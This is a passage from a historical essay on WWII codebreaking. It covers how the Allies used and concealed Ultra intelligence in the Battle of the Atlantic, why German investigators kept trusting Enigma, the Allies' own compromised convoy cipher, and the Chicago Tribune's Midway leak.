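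Hinsley credits the whole improvement to Ultra, but not all of it came from evasive routing. Some came from Germany's decision to move 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean. Hinsley counts that decision as an effect of Ultra because Ultra had helped the British sink so many of Rommel's supply ships.

Rohwer's figures for the share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats found are more direct evidence.

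| Period | Allied reading of U-boat signals | Convoys found by U-boats |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | Up to date | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | None until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often up to date | 20% |

German codebreaking partly explains why U-boats found a larger share of convoys in 1942. The Operations Evaluation Group found that the Germans had useful decrypts on 37% of the convoys it studied between July and December. The size of the U-boat fleet does not explain the rise. An average of 24 U-boats were on the convoy routes in the second half of 1942, only slightly more than a year earlier. By January 1943 there were about 40, but they found a smaller share of the convoys.

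The same study could not measure the value of evasion. The Allies had timely decrypts about a U-boat group in 20 cases between March 1943 and March 1944, and the group still found a convoy in 16 of them. When the Allies had no timely decrypts, U-boat groups found a convoy in 15 of 17 cases. The difference is small, but the count omits every convoy that passed safely elsewhere while a group searched the wrong area.

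Even with records from both sides, the analysts also could not attribute any Allied route change to a decrypt rather than to direction-finding or air reconnaissance. Between December 1942 and May 1943 the Allies diverted every convoy but one at least once, sometimes because of ice or storms and sometimes merely to confuse the Germans. During the war, a German officer trying to identify the diversions prompted by decrypts would have had far less evidence than the analysts did.

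### Ten months without the U-boat cipher

In early 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted a new key, which the Germans called Triton. At first it harmed the Allies less than they might have expected, because until July most of the U-boats were hunting individually off the American coast, where they needed few radio orders. But when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes, the Allies badly needed the decrypts they had lost. An experimental group of only six U-boats had already intercepted five of six slow westbound convoys in May and June.

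Bletchley could still read the signals of the vessels that escorted U-boats in and out of port, and those of U-boats training in the Baltic. So Winn, in the Tracking Room, knew roughly how many U-boats were at sea, but the signals didn't show where they went after leaving the coast. To work that out, he relied on direction-finding, sightings, attacks and his knowledge of Dönitz's habits.

On 30 October 1942, sailors from the destroyer Petard boarded the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean and recovered secret documents. Two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned, according to Heroes of Our Time's *Peril on the sea*. The papers helped Bletchley break Triton in December.

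### Too many U-boats to avoid

The Germans were also reading Allied signals. By December 1942 their naval codebreakers were reading 80% of the messages in the main convoy cipher, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, and they sometimes knew of a convoy's movements ten or twenty hours in advance.

In February 1943 each side was reading the other's signals about ON 166, a convoy sailing west from Britain. On the 18th the Germans read a signal giving its position and ordered a long patrol line across its path. Bletchley read that order the next day, and the Allies sent the convoy around the southern end of the line. The Germans then read a signal showing that the convoy had turned south-west, and they added four U-boats to extend the line. Bletchley read this order on the 20th, too late to turn the convoy again. In a six-day battle the U-boats sank 15 ships and lost two of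 their own.

By early March about 60 U-boats were operating on the North Atlantic convoy routes. According to ibiblio, there were so many that their lines covered most possible detours, and a convoy that avoided one group could run into another. Bletchley was also unable to read the U-boat cipher again for about ten days after a German code change. In the first twenty days of March, four eastbound convoys lost 40 of their 202 ships.

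Evasion no longer worked reliably, so the Allies depended more on fighting the U-boats around the convoys. They had stronger escorts, better radar, long-range aircraft, and support groups that could reinforce a threatened convoy. In March the U-boats sank 48 ships in North Atlantic convoys and lost six of their own number. In May they sank 19 and lost 34, and Dönitz withdrew most of the survivors.

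Decrypts helped the Allies decide which convoys to reinforce. Reinforcing a convoy was much less likely to reveal the codebreaking than attacking a secret meeting place. A U-boat that had been following a convoy and reporting its position by radio could expect to meet warships and aircraft, so the Germans could explain the U-boat's loss without suspecting a broken cipher.

### The supply ships of June 1941

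The Admiralty had already tried using Enigma to attack ships in remote places. Germany had sent tankers and supply ships into the Atlantic to support the battleship Bismarck, which the British sank on 27 May 1941. Bletchley had just begun to read naval Enigma using material from U-110, and instructions to U-boats revealed where the supply ships were.

The Admiralty decided to attack most of the German supply ships but to spare two, Gedania and Gonzenheim, because losing them all would look suspicious. Royal Navy ships came across both by accident on 4 June. The Admiralty could hardly have told its captains to ignore an enemy supply ship without explaining why. Gonzenheim and the tanker Esso Hamburg met British warships on the same day but more than 2,000 miles apart, judging by the positions in Wikipedia's *List of shipwrecks in June 1941*.

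A British interrogation report in the U-boat Archive names seven recently sunk supply ships from which the British had taken prisoners. The losses largely destroyed the German system for supplying ships and U-boats from the surface. They also prompted a German inquiry, which did not blame Enigma.

The Admiralty took a considerable risk, because evasive routing had barely begun. If the 1.5 million tons that Hinsley cites is right, even a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing the cipher would have meant an expected loss of 150,000 tons of Allied shipping over the next six months. The accidental captures raised the danger beyond what the Admiralty had intended, and the secret was then safe only if the Germans put the captures down to bad luck.

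### Hunting the refuelling U-boats

Germany replaced the surface tankers with large fuel-carrying submarines, nicknamed "milk cows". Most U-boats were small and could normally spend 16 to 20 days on patrol, or 32 to 36 with refuelling. Sinking one refueller could therefore cut short the patrols of many other U-boats. Its meeting places were especially easy to predict because the Germans had to arrange them in advance by radio.

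After the US Navy set up its own tracking room under Knowles, an unsigned report to Admiral Ernest King, the commander of the US Fleet, proposed attacking the refuellers. According to the report, as quoted by HistoryNet, the Americans could identify a refuelling area "up to a week or ten days in advance". The Allies had discovered several refuelling meetings in the spring of 1943 but had not attacked them. The Operations Evaluation Group suggests that they either lacked the ships or wanted to protect the source.

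By June they had escort carriers, small aircraft carriers with perhaps twenty aircraft, which could operate where land-based aircraft could not reach. On 24 May Dönitz ordered 16 U-boats to a map square whose letters he had disguised as TT. Winn thought it was about 200 miles east of Nova Scotia. Knowles, who had trained under him, correctly placed it some 600 miles south-west of the Azores. The Germans had left three U-boats in the north to send misleading signals, and on 5 June London still estimated that 20 were there.

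Knowles's estimate allowed the US Navy to steer a convoy well to the south. The Navy also sent the escort carrier Bogue against the U-boats. Her aircraft attacked three on 4 June and sank U-217 the next day. On 12 June they sank U-118, a minelayer serving as a refueller, within six miles of a meeting place that the Germans had announced by radio on 31 May.

The carrier Core sank another refueller, U-487, on 13 July, but Ultra's part is less clear. The Operations Evaluation Group found that relevant decrypts were then arriving at least four days late. According to ibiblio, an Allied convoy was passing within nine miles of U-487's assigned meeting place, so the carrier had an ordinary reason to be nearby. Such encounters made the other attacks easier to explain. In August the U-boat command told its crews that carriers protecting the convoys between America and Gibraltar were responsible for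 many attacks, and mentioned them in connection with several "unexplained" losses.

To estimate how much decrypts helped, the Operations Evaluation Group counted a U-boat as exposed for up to five days if the Allies had read a message giving its position. The table covers the central Atlantic from 1 June to 15 September 1943.

| U-boats | Days in the area | Attacks | Sunk | Chance of being sunk per day |
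|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed by a decrypt | 246 | 9 | 5 | 2.0% |
| Not exposed | 1,673 | 35 | 10 | 0.6% |

An exposed U-boat was thus about three times as likely to be sunk on a given day. The figure rests on only five sinkings, and some of these U-boats were probably easier targets anyway because they had surfaced to refuel. But the figure also leaves out some of Ultra's value. The Americans had learned from earlier decrypts how the Germans arranged refuelling, so a burst of radio traffic from one small area could reveal a meeting even when nobody could yet read the messages.

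### Decrypts disguised as direction-finding

The Americans gave fewer people access to Ultra than the British did. Winn could discuss U-boats with naval headquarters in Liverpool over a scrambled telephone. In Washington, only Knowles, his deputy and an enlisted clerk could enter the locked room where the decrypts arrived. About half a dozen senior officers on the combined staffs knew that Ultra existed, but the commands at sea did not.

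Knowles therefore combined the decrypts with direction-finding reports and sent the carriers estimates of U-boat positions, using direction-finding and sightings as cover. The US Navy had 30 to 35 listening stations around the Atlantic. When a U-boat transmitted, each station measured the direction of the signal, and lines drawn from the stations in those directions crossed near the U-boat. A first estimate could reach Washington within half an hour. Specialists could also recognise individual radio operators by how they sent Morse code, which gave Knowles another way to explain how he knew where a particular U-boat was.

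The direction-finding story was good cover because it was often partly true. Any U-boat signal that Bletchley decrypted could also have revealed the U-boat's position to a direction-finding station, and the carrier groups had their own direction-finders for the last part of the search. But only 15–20% of the shore stations' estimates earned the best grade, "within 50 miles". A carrier commander who repeatedly found U-boats much closer than that to the predicted position might have wondered how Washington could be so accurate, and one called Knowles a "soothsayer".

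Knowles told the carrier commanders where to go but could not tell them how he knew. He said the Americans always had some supporting evidence before an attack, though it was sometimes weak. In one operation, which he remembered as being in the western South Atlantic, they had only a questionable aircraft sighting and a partial direction-finding estimate. They sank a refueller and two other U-boats, and Winn sent him a message calling the result "too true to be good".

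### The argument between London and Washington

In April 1943, before the attacks on refuellers began, Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, warned King not to risk something "so valuable to us". King replied that they were not getting the fullest value from it. The dispute resumed in March 1944, after aircraft from the carrier Block Island sank two U-boats that the Allies believed were heading for a refuelling meeting. Pound's successor, Admiral Andrew Cunningham, urged King to stop attacking these meetings because the attacks might lead the Germans to make major changes to Enigma. King refused.

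The British had good reasons to worry. They had already been unable to read the U-boat cipher for most of 1942, and the invasion of France was less than three months away. If the Germans had come to suspect naval Enigma, they might also have changed the army and air force versions. Knowles later acknowledged that the British "had so much more to lose". The gains and risks were also unevenly shared. King was responsible for protecting the central Atlantic, but a general change to Enigma would have hurt every Allied command.

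King argued that a sudden halt to the attacks would make the Germans more suspicious. His argument is not very convincing, because the carriers could have kept hunting other U-boats while leaving some refuelling meetings alone. The Germans would have found it hard to tell this from better luck.

Knowles's better argument was that Germany was preparing faster submarines and a radio system that could send a whole message in about ten seconds, too quickly for direction-finding and perhaps for reliable interception. If the Allies were likely to lose much of their intelligence soon anyway, the decision rule favoured using it while it lasted. But this argument was stronger for the U-boat war than for Ultra as a whole, because the new radio system would not have protected German army messages in France.

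The Royal Navy was taking similar risks. The Allies knew from decrypts that two German tankers, Charlotte Schliemann and Brake, were refuelling U-boats at remote meeting places in the Indian Ocean. On 12 February 1944 the British destroyer Relentless intercepted Charlotte Schliemann after a flying boat had sighted her. On 12 March aircraft from the escort carrier Battler found Brake, and the destroyer Roebuck attacked her. Both crews scuttled their ships. The aircraft offered the Germans another explanation for how the tankers had been found, but two such losses in a month in so large an ocean were hard to attribute to chance, and the second made the Germans suspicious again. Cunningham was therefore asking King to avoid a kind of attack that the Royal Navy had just made, although the German reaction to the loss of Brake may have given Cunningham more reason for caution.

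The British also had a way to attack refuellers that put Ultra at less risk. Submarines based in western France had to cross the Bay of Biscay, where British aircraft patrolled constantly. Of the 16 refuellers that the Allies sank, six were on their way to or from their stations, five of them in the bay. The Operations Evaluation Group found that decrypts played no part in these six sinkings, because the Germans did not mention the refuellers by radio until the boats reached their stations. Of the ten sunk on station, decrypts could have led the Allies directly to five. The Americans did use Ultra to sink valuable submarines, but the Allies would probably have sunk a substantial part of the refuelling fleet without it.

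### Capturing U-505

On 4 June 1944 an American group under Captain Daniel Gallery forced U-505 to the surface off West Africa. According to Johnson, the crew began jumping into the sea after about two minutes of gunfire, and Gallery told his ships that he wanted to capture the submarine. His men boarded it, stopped it from sinking and towed it to Bermuda.

The Allies would land in Normandy two days later. If Germany had learned that the Americans had an intact U-boat with its Enigma and current papers, it might have changed its ciphers just as the Allies most needed to read them. King was reportedly so angry that he considered a court martial. The US Navy ordered Gallery's sailors to keep silent and held the 58 surviving Germans in Louisiana, where they were not allowed to write home or meet with the Red Cross. Germany assumed that U-505 had sunk with all hands.

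Knowles thought the capture was of "inestimable value", chiefly because it yielded the new charts that the Germans used to disguise positions. It also gave the Americans acoustic torpedoes, which homed in on the sound of a ship's propellers. He believed the captured torpedoes had led to the development of Foxer, a noisemaker that ships towed as a decoy, but the Allies had been using Foxer since the autumn of 1943. By June 1944, according to Beesly, Bletchley was usually reading U-boat signals without delay, so U-505 offered a smaller gain than U-110 had in 1941, and at a more dangerous time. Most carrier commanders did not know about Ultra, and if Gallery was among them, he could not have weighed that risk properly.

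### How decisive was Ultra at sea?

HistoryNet agrees with Hinsley that Ultra alone caused the sudden fall in losses in 1941, because new technology, more escorts and wider air cover cannot explain it. If this means that evasive routing alone reduced losses, the claim is too strong, because Germany also transferred U-boats to the Mediterranean. But it is hard to explain without the decrypts why U-boats found only 4% of convoys that summer.

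Historians disagree more about 1943. Rohwer ranked Ultra first among the causes of the Allied victory that spring and thought the turning point would have come months later without it, perhaps too late for a landing in Normandy in June 1944. Hinsley called Ultra's influence enormous but listed it alongside aircraft, radar, shipborne direction-finding and support groups. Beesly considered it "a war winner" but not the only one, and gave most of the credit to the men who did the fighting. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, finds it paradoxical that the great convoy battles of early 1943 took place while the British were often reading Enigma as fast as the Germans.

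The Allies could read the U-boats' orders in March 1943 and still suffered terrible losses, which weakens the case for ranking Ultra first that year. By May they had improved mainly in their ability to fight the U-boats they could not avoid. But decrypts helped them send their limited support groups and aircraft where they were most needed, and the winter's evasions had saved ships that the U-boats would otherwise have sunk. Rohwer may therefore be right that victory would have come months later without Ultra, even if escorts and aircraft contributed more to the fighting in May.

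The Operations Evaluation Group's figures for the following winter leave the same uncertainty. From September 1943 to March 1944, the rate at which U-boats found convoys was about two-thirds of its late-1942 level, and the rate at which they sank ships was about one-sixth of its late-1942 level. The Allies were reading U-boat signals again, but they had also improved their escorts and replaced the convoy cipher that the Germans had been reading. The analysts could not determine how much each change had contributed to the decline.

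## Why German investigators kept trusting Enigma

German officers had been asking since 1939, long before the loss of the tanker Brake, whether an enemy could read Enigma. Each time they settled on another explanation or a less serious version of the problem. Some of their reasoning was poor, but their evidence was mostly ships that ran into trouble and convoys that never appeared, and the Allies were supplying other explanations for both.

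### How quickly suspicion should grow

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that the enemy is reading a cipher, or odds of 1 to 99. An enemy warship then turns up at a secret meeting place. If this is three times as likely when the enemy is reading the cipher as when he is not, the investigator should triple the odds. Five such incidents bring the odds to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%.

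Cover makes an incident likely even if the cipher is sound. Where Allied aircraft patrol constantly, a U-boat could easily meet one by chance. If cover cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.2, the same five incidents raise the probability that the cipher is broken to only about 2.5%.

| Incidents | Probability if each is 3 times likelier | Probability if each is 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
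| 1 | 3% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5.9% |

At the lower ratio, it would take 26 incidents to make a broken cipher more likely than not, provided the investigator carries the updated probability from each incident to the next. An investigator who dismisses each incident because radar could explain it, and then starts the next inquiry at 1% again, will never become suspicious. The calculation is also valid only if the incidents are independent. A powerful new radar would explain all of them at once, so the investigator has to compare it with a broken cipher as an explanation for the whole series.

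### Polish decrypts in German hands

In late 1939 German army codebreakers obtained Polish papers that included decrypts of German messages. *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret American article by Joseph Meyer, describes how they investigated whether the Poles had really broken Enigma and, if so, how. They noticed that the Polish bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually well. Captured Polish codebreakers said they had broken the machine, but the interrogators got no details of the method.

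The German experts recognized that operators weakened Enigma by enciphering each message's starting position twice. They thought exploiting this would take a special machine or a long operation with punched cards, and doubted that the Poles had attempted anything so large. But the Poles had built such a machine, the bomba. Other German codebreakers blamed careless operators who had sent several messages on the same settings.

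In 1940 the Germans ended the double encipherment and raised the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten. These changes were sensible, but they gave the Germans a reason to treat later evidence as out of date. In 1943 or 1944 two Polish officers in a prison camp at Hamburg volunteered that their bureau had read Enigma for several years before the war. They had been too senior to know the method, and the mathematician who questioned them "did not bother to get details". The Germans, who in Meyer's words were "told, but not shown", concluded that the Poles had once read some traffic but that there was no current threat.

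### The naval inquiries of 1941 and early 1943

In 1941 the German navy investigated how the British had found the Bismarck and then most of her supply ships. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents for the loss of the Bismarck. Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, who ran the naval communications service, cleared Enigma. Admiral Kurt Fricke of the naval staff argued that nothing in the movements of British ships suggested they were reading German messages. His argument is hard to reconcile with the loss of so many supply ships within weeks, although the British did find two of them by accident. It is unclear whether the inquiry led to the disguised chart squares and the four-rotor U-boat key that followed, because the navy may have planned both anyway.

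Early in 1943 Dönitz asked Maertens to investigate again. Convoys seemed to be going around the U-boat groups. Apart from chance sightings, the few convoys that U-boats sighted in February had each met only a single boat at the end of a patrol line. Allied destroyers had come upon U-459 refuelling an Italian submarine in mid-ocean, far from any destroyer base or normal convoy route. German codebreakers were also reading Allied reports of where the U-boats were thought to be. One April report put twenty U-boats in an area where a group of eighteen was operating.

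According to Weapons and Warfare, Maertens pointed out that the Allied reports themselves credited direction-finding. Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting U-boat departures. The British had only vague information about two of the U-boat groups, and he thought decrypts would have given them exact positions. He conceded that, at worst, the enemy might have captured a keyword that modified the settings. His remedy was to divide the traffic among separate regional keys.

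The Allies had credited direction-finding in their reports partly to hide Ultra from their own captains, and this also misled the Germans who read them. Maertens's point about the vagueness of the positions was weaker, because Bletchley sometimes struggled to work out the disguised chart squares, and a careful Allied officer might have made a position less precise before passing it on.

Dönitz accepted the verdict, though uneasily. On 27 April German codebreakers discovered that the Allies had located five U-boats in a refuelling area where no boat had used its radio for several days. Direction-finding could not easily explain this, and Dönitz called it "disquieting" in his war diary. A few days later, for reasons that went beyond ciphers, he replaced Maertens with Maertens's chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel. Stummel maintained that "repeated and thorough investigations" had shown Enigma to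 be unbreakable. He treated the earlier findings as fresh evidence, though they had rested on much the same reasoning.

### Radar, real and imaginary

On 2 February 1943 the Germans recovered a new type of radar from a British bomber that had come down at Rotterdam. It worked on a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, which the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect, so an aircraft could surprise a U-boat on the surface. Dönitz decided that, apart from "two or three doubtful cases", the enemy was finding his U-boats mainly by airborne radar. When convoy SC 127 avoided a group of U-boats in April, he thought the most likely cause was an "extraordinary location device" whose effects his crews could not observe. No incident could disprove this explanation, because such a device could account for any of them.

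The British encouraged this belief. Hinsley said they told their pilots, if captured, to tell German interrogators about a miraculous radar that could detect even a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. He said they also let captured U-boat men write home from prison camp. He thought the Germans believed the story. It is hard to judge how much the rumours added, because the Germans already had a real radar set to worry about.

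They also feared that the Allies could detect signals given off by the U-boats' own receivers. NSA's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* calls this fear "the radiation specter". According to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy codebreaking unit OP-20-G, a prisoner from a Wellington bomber did much to calm fears about Allied search receivers in December 1943. Prisoners could therefore dispel a false explanation that helped the Allies, as well as plant one.

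Radar was a good explanation for how an aircraft found a U-boat a few miles away, but a much weaker one for why the aircraft had flown to that part of the ocean.

### August 1943: the agent and the meeting places

On 10 August 1943 the German navy received a report through Switzerland that the Americans had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014) reproduces the message, which describes the source as a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. The secretary may have been a German agent or may have talked to Swiss officials who passed the news on. Meyer says that German military intelligence considered the source its best in Washington.

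The report was essentially right. The naval staff wrote in its war diary that the claim was "very improbable" but ordered another careful check. The cipher-security department ruled out continuous reading of German messages but said the enemy might have taken cipher papers from a sunken U-boat. As a remedy, it changed the Enigma settings with a keyword, "Andromeda".

In an earlier example, each holder of an Enigma opened a sealed envelope containing the keyword "Danzig". D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so the operator added four to each rotor number in the day's key. The next three letters shifted the ring settings, and the fifth shifted every letter in the plugboard connections. An enemy who had captured the key list but not the keyword had 8 rotor orders and 26 sets of plugboard connections to try, or 208 combinations. An enemy with no key list faced 336 rotor orders and about 140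 trillion plugboard arrangements, with or without a keyword. Since the bombes were built to find unknown keys, adding a keyword did little to stop them.

The navy also examined its U-boat meeting places. It found that Allied forces had visited every one in early August, apparently from the 3rd to the 11th, a marked change from before. According to Meyer, the navy considered whether the Allies had broken Enigma, but only as a "tentative" possibility. It left the question unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason.

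In one case that month, two U-boats were trying to rescue the crew of the damaged U-604 off Brazil. The Americans read the first arrangement within a day, and aircraft kept interrupting the rescue. On 12 August U-boat headquarters told one captain to propose the next meeting place using disguised chart squares and an extra encipherment reserved for officers. This delayed the Americans' reading of his proposal by eight days, so a modest precaution could work even when nobody had identified the problem.

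Suppose the agent's report was ten times as likely if the Allies were reading the cipher as if they were not. The report would then have raised the probability that they were reading it from 2.5% to about 20%, or from 71% to 96%, depending on how suspicious the Germans already were. By keeping earlier suspicion low, cover at sea also helped protect Ultra from a leak in Washington.

Even 20% should have alarmed a navy that ran its U-boats by radio. The navy could have tested Enigma by using it to announce a fake meeting in an empty part of the ocean, then watching from a distance to see who came. If Allied forces had appeared, radar could not have explained it, because there would have been no U-boat at the meeting point to detect. If they had appeared again after a complete change of keys, a captured key list would also have been an unlikely explanation, leaving the Germans to choose between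 a traitor and a broken cipher.

### The crisis and changes of 1944

After Brake was lost on 12 March 1944, the captain of a U-boat that had been refuelling from her reported that refuelling meetings were presumably "systematically compromised". That morning German codebreakers had also warned that the Allies were interfering with a meeting south of Cape Town. According to *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, another US Navy history, within two days headquarters sent a refueller and three other U-boats special settings based on crew members' names, which only those four captains could work out. Over the next four weeks it sent eight such settings, until every U-boat at sea had a new keyword. These steps guarded against a captured machine or a prisoner who talked, but not against codebreaking.

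To see the problem as the Germans would, American analysts counted 48 major U-boat meetings between September 1943 and March 1944 and found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. They thought the pattern was too irregular to prove much to an enemy who believed Allied patrols were almost everywhere, except perhaps in the southern Indian Ocean. The German inquiry apparently concluded in April that the Allies could have found both tankers by direction-finding and the study of radio traffic alone.

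During the alarm, an American command broadcast an estimate of U-843's position based on Ultra, and the Germans decrypted it. They asked the captain when and where the enemy had seen him. He replied that he knew of no Allied sighting, only two by neutrals. The estimate was very accurate, but he had sent a radio message six days earlier, so direction-finding could still explain it.

Stummel's main remedy was to give each U-boat its own key. The navy wanted to limit the damage from a capture, but the change also made the codebreakers' work far harder. The first individual keys were issued shortly after D-Day, and by February 1945 they carried most of the U-boat command's operational traffic. The Allies broke only two or three of them.

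In July 1944 the navy finally asked Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to try to break its own Enigma. He began with no knowledge of the machine and a staff of twelve, which soon shrank. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) reports that within six months he found an attack that needed only 25 letters of correctly guessed text. Meyer puts the figure at 50. Frowein received a medal, and the navy ordered changes to the rotors, but they came too late to matter.

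### Why the inquiries failed

Hinsley thought the Germans had failed mainly because they underrated British methods and machinery. They had considered a machine attack in 1939 but misjudged how much effort an enemy would put into one. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told them of a "very large joint 'park'" of punched-card equipment, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up. Wolfgang Franz, a mathematician in the armed forces' cipher bureau, said after the war that his colleagues knew many supposedly unbreakable systems could be solved "if serious efforts were made".

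The investigators were also judging their own system, since the naval communications service both issued the ciphers and investigated their security. Wilhelm Fenner, the chief codebreaker at the armed forces' bureau, had helped develop the plugboard, and even after the war he would not state as a fact that the Poles had broken Enigma. When experts warned the army in 1942 that all its hand ciphers were solvable, its communications staff replied that Germany had won all its battles with them so far. The staff refused to let the experts examine real German traffic, so the experts tested Enigma as the manual described it and missed the habits on which Bletchley based its guesses.

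German investigators also took false comfort from their failure to break Allied cipher machines. They had put little effort into those machines, so the failure was poor evidence that either Enigma or the similar British Typex was secure. After the war, German codebreakers argued that, because Enigma was unreadable, nobody could have expected them to break Typex.

Germany had six major codebreaking organisations, and the evidence was scattered among them because they were rivals. Fenner never saw the captured Polish papers because he was on bad terms with the army officer who held them. The armed forces' bureau did not learn of the agent's report from Washington because an order from Hitler restricted who could know secrets. According to Meyer, the navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, although he also records that naval representatives attended some of the 1943 interrogations.

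Ratcliff argues that this kind of organisational failure mattered more than any technical flaw in Enigma. Her article *Search for Security* says that naval investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. The evidence supports her about the methods, but the signs were less obvious at the time because many came with a plausible cover story. Better organisation would have helped most by showing one person the Polish decrypts, the agent's report and the evidence from the August meetings together, since none of the three was conclusive alone.

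### Did the Germans know?

Hinsley said the Germans "never really did tumble" to the truth. Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans acted and spoke as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, though they suspected treason or captured keys.

Some German officers did doubt Enigma's security. In late 1942 General Martini, the air force's chief signal officer, called it only "50 percent secure" and banned sending operational orders by radio. In 1944 army experts studied how an enemy with extensive machinery could exploit a compromised key. The army used couriers and radio silence before its Ardennes offensive that December. At security conferences that winter, officers worried that the military Enigma had not changed throughout the war. They ordered 12,000 rotors with adjustable notches, which would have made the machine step less predictably. The manufacturer had been ready to produce them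 since February 1943, but officials had delayed because they still considered Enigma secure.

Other evidence favours Hinsley. The Germans trusted their Tunny teleprinter cipher completely and recommended cipher teleprinters for their most secret messages, even though Bletchley was reading Tunny too. Meyer himself concedes that the Germans apparently never discovered that Enigma had been broken, since they never made the simple changes that would have made it unreadable. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreakers, still insisted that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. According to Ratcliff, he argued that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph.

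The two views are compatible if the Germans suspected stolen keys rather than daily codebreaking, and so took precautions that made Bletchley's work harder without ending it. Meyer concludes from this that an enemy's partial knowledge did not destroy the source, although Allied doctrine assumed it would, and warns that the source's survival does not prove that the doctrine protected it.

### The Allies' own slow discoveries

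Allied codebreakers made some of the same mistakes about their own ciphers. Times Higher Education reports that German decrypts revealed the location of up to 60% of North Atlantic convoys between 1940 and 1943 and gave warning of the British landings in Norway and at Dieppe. The Germans may also have read up to 70% of Soviet air force messages. They had no known success against the main Allied cipher machines. But the British and Americans used a codebook system, Naval Cypher No. 3, for convoys, and Dönitz said the codebreakers who read it gave him half of his intelligence.

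The British learned from Enigma decrypts in December 1942 that the Germans were reading this cipher, but did not replace it until 10 June 1943. Hinsley dated the end of the German success to 1942, but OP-20-G lists about 40 suspected or confirmed cases in the first half of 1943. Bletchley had devised a safer system by 1941, but testing, production and distribution took until the middle of 1943 for the Royal Navy and January 1944 for the US Navy. Meanwhile the Admiralty was reassured that the landings in North Africa had surprised the Germans, much as Fricke had been reassured by the movements of British ships.

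In Washington, the section of OP-20-G that studied U-boat traffic became suspicious in February 1943, when U-boats shifted to intercept convoy ON 166. It could not prove anything because it did not receive the orders that rerouted convoys and had to fight even for daily estimates of their positions. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* explains that a codebreaker who disguises his source leaves other explanations open, and that officials are reluctant to replace a major cipher without unmistakable proof.

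The proof came in May from two messages about convoy HX 237. The German message placed the convoy at 43°57′ north, 48°25′ west, at a particular hour on 6 May, making 9.3 knots. Once the section gained access to the convoy files, it found an Allied signal that gave 43°56′ north, 48°27′ west, and 9.5 knots for the same hour. The positions were less than two nautical miles apart, and the German one was only the midpoint of a chart square. The section submitted the match at once, and the US Navy's high command accepted it.

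The Germans also obtained a copy of the cipher that the American military attaché in Cairo used and exploited it when Rommel was at his most dangerous. Once the Americans found out, they gave the attaché a cipher machine. The British army changed all its systems after it captured a German radio-intelligence company in North Africa in 1942 and discovered what the company had been reading.

The Allies acted faster when they could compare an enemy document with one of their own. German investigators rarely had that chance. Their codebreakers lost the ability to read Naval Cypher No. 3 two months before the agent's warning, and reading it had been their best hope of finding an Allied message that repeated the contents of a German one.

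## The Chicago Tribune's report on Midway

On Sunday 7 June 1942, the Chicago Tribune published an article headlined "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". It listed the Japanese ships that had just fought at Midway, sorted by battle group. The list came almost directly from a secret American message based largely on JN-25 decrypts. Japanese investigators could have compared the article with their own navy's messages.

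### A secret message on a passenger ship

On 31 May, four days before the main battle, Admiral Nimitz sent his commanders at sea an estimate of the approaching Japanese force. The table compares the main ships in that estimate with the list the Tribune published. The details of the estimate come from the U.S. Navy's later report on the battle, and those of the list come from its author's description to a grand jury.

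| Group | Nimitz's estimate | The published list |
|---|---|---|
| Striking force | Carriers Akagi, Kaga, Soryu and Hiryu; two Kirishima-class battleships; two Tone-class cruisers | The same |
| Support force | One carrier; two Kirishima-class battleships; four Mogami-class cruisers; one Atago-class cruiser | One small carrier; two Kirishimas; four Mogamis; one light cruiser |
| Occupation force | Cruisers of the Takao and Myoko classes; seaplane carriers Chitose and Chiyoda; transports | Four "cruisers", including "Chakas", Myoko and "Choda"; transports |

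The transport Barnett picked up the message on her way to San Diego with more than 1,200 survivors of the aircraft carrier Lexington, which had sunk in the Battle of the Coral Sea. The message was not addressed to the Barnett, and her officers did not normally decode such traffic. According to the U.S. Navy's *Conversation of Mr Stanley Johnston with respect to Newspaper Article* (1942), they began doing so at the request of Commander Morton Seligman, the Lexington's second-in-command. He had five qualified decoding officers with him and wanted his department heads to see every message.

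Seligman shared his quarters with Stanley Johnston, a Tribune reporter who had sailed on the Lexington. Johnston had helped rescue wounded men during the battle, and the ship's captain recommended him for a medal. Officers came to the suite every day to drink coffee and hear the news. According to an account by the historian Elliot Carlson on HistoryNet, Seligman sometimes read messages aloud or passed them around. The courier was supposed to keep each message in sight and take it back, much as a Special Liaison Unit officer did with Ultra, but Seligman outranked him.

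One officer remembered Seligman reading from Nimitz's message on the afternoon of 31 May. That evening, several officers saw a pencilled outline of the Japanese force on scratch paper on his table. None of them could later say what had happened to the paper. Seligman, who was still suffering from injuries and concussion, said he did not remember the message, although his initials were on it.

### How the story reached the front page

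Johnston was in the Tribune's newsroom on the night of 6 June when Nimitz announced that a great victory was in the making. He showed his notes on the Japanese fleet to the managing editor, J. Loy Maloney, who assigned another writer, Wayne Thomis, to help him. Johnston looked up details in Jane's Fighting Ships, a standard reference book. Thomis added that the information came from naval intelligence, though neither he nor Maloney knew how close this was to the truth. Maloney also put a false Washington dateline on the story.

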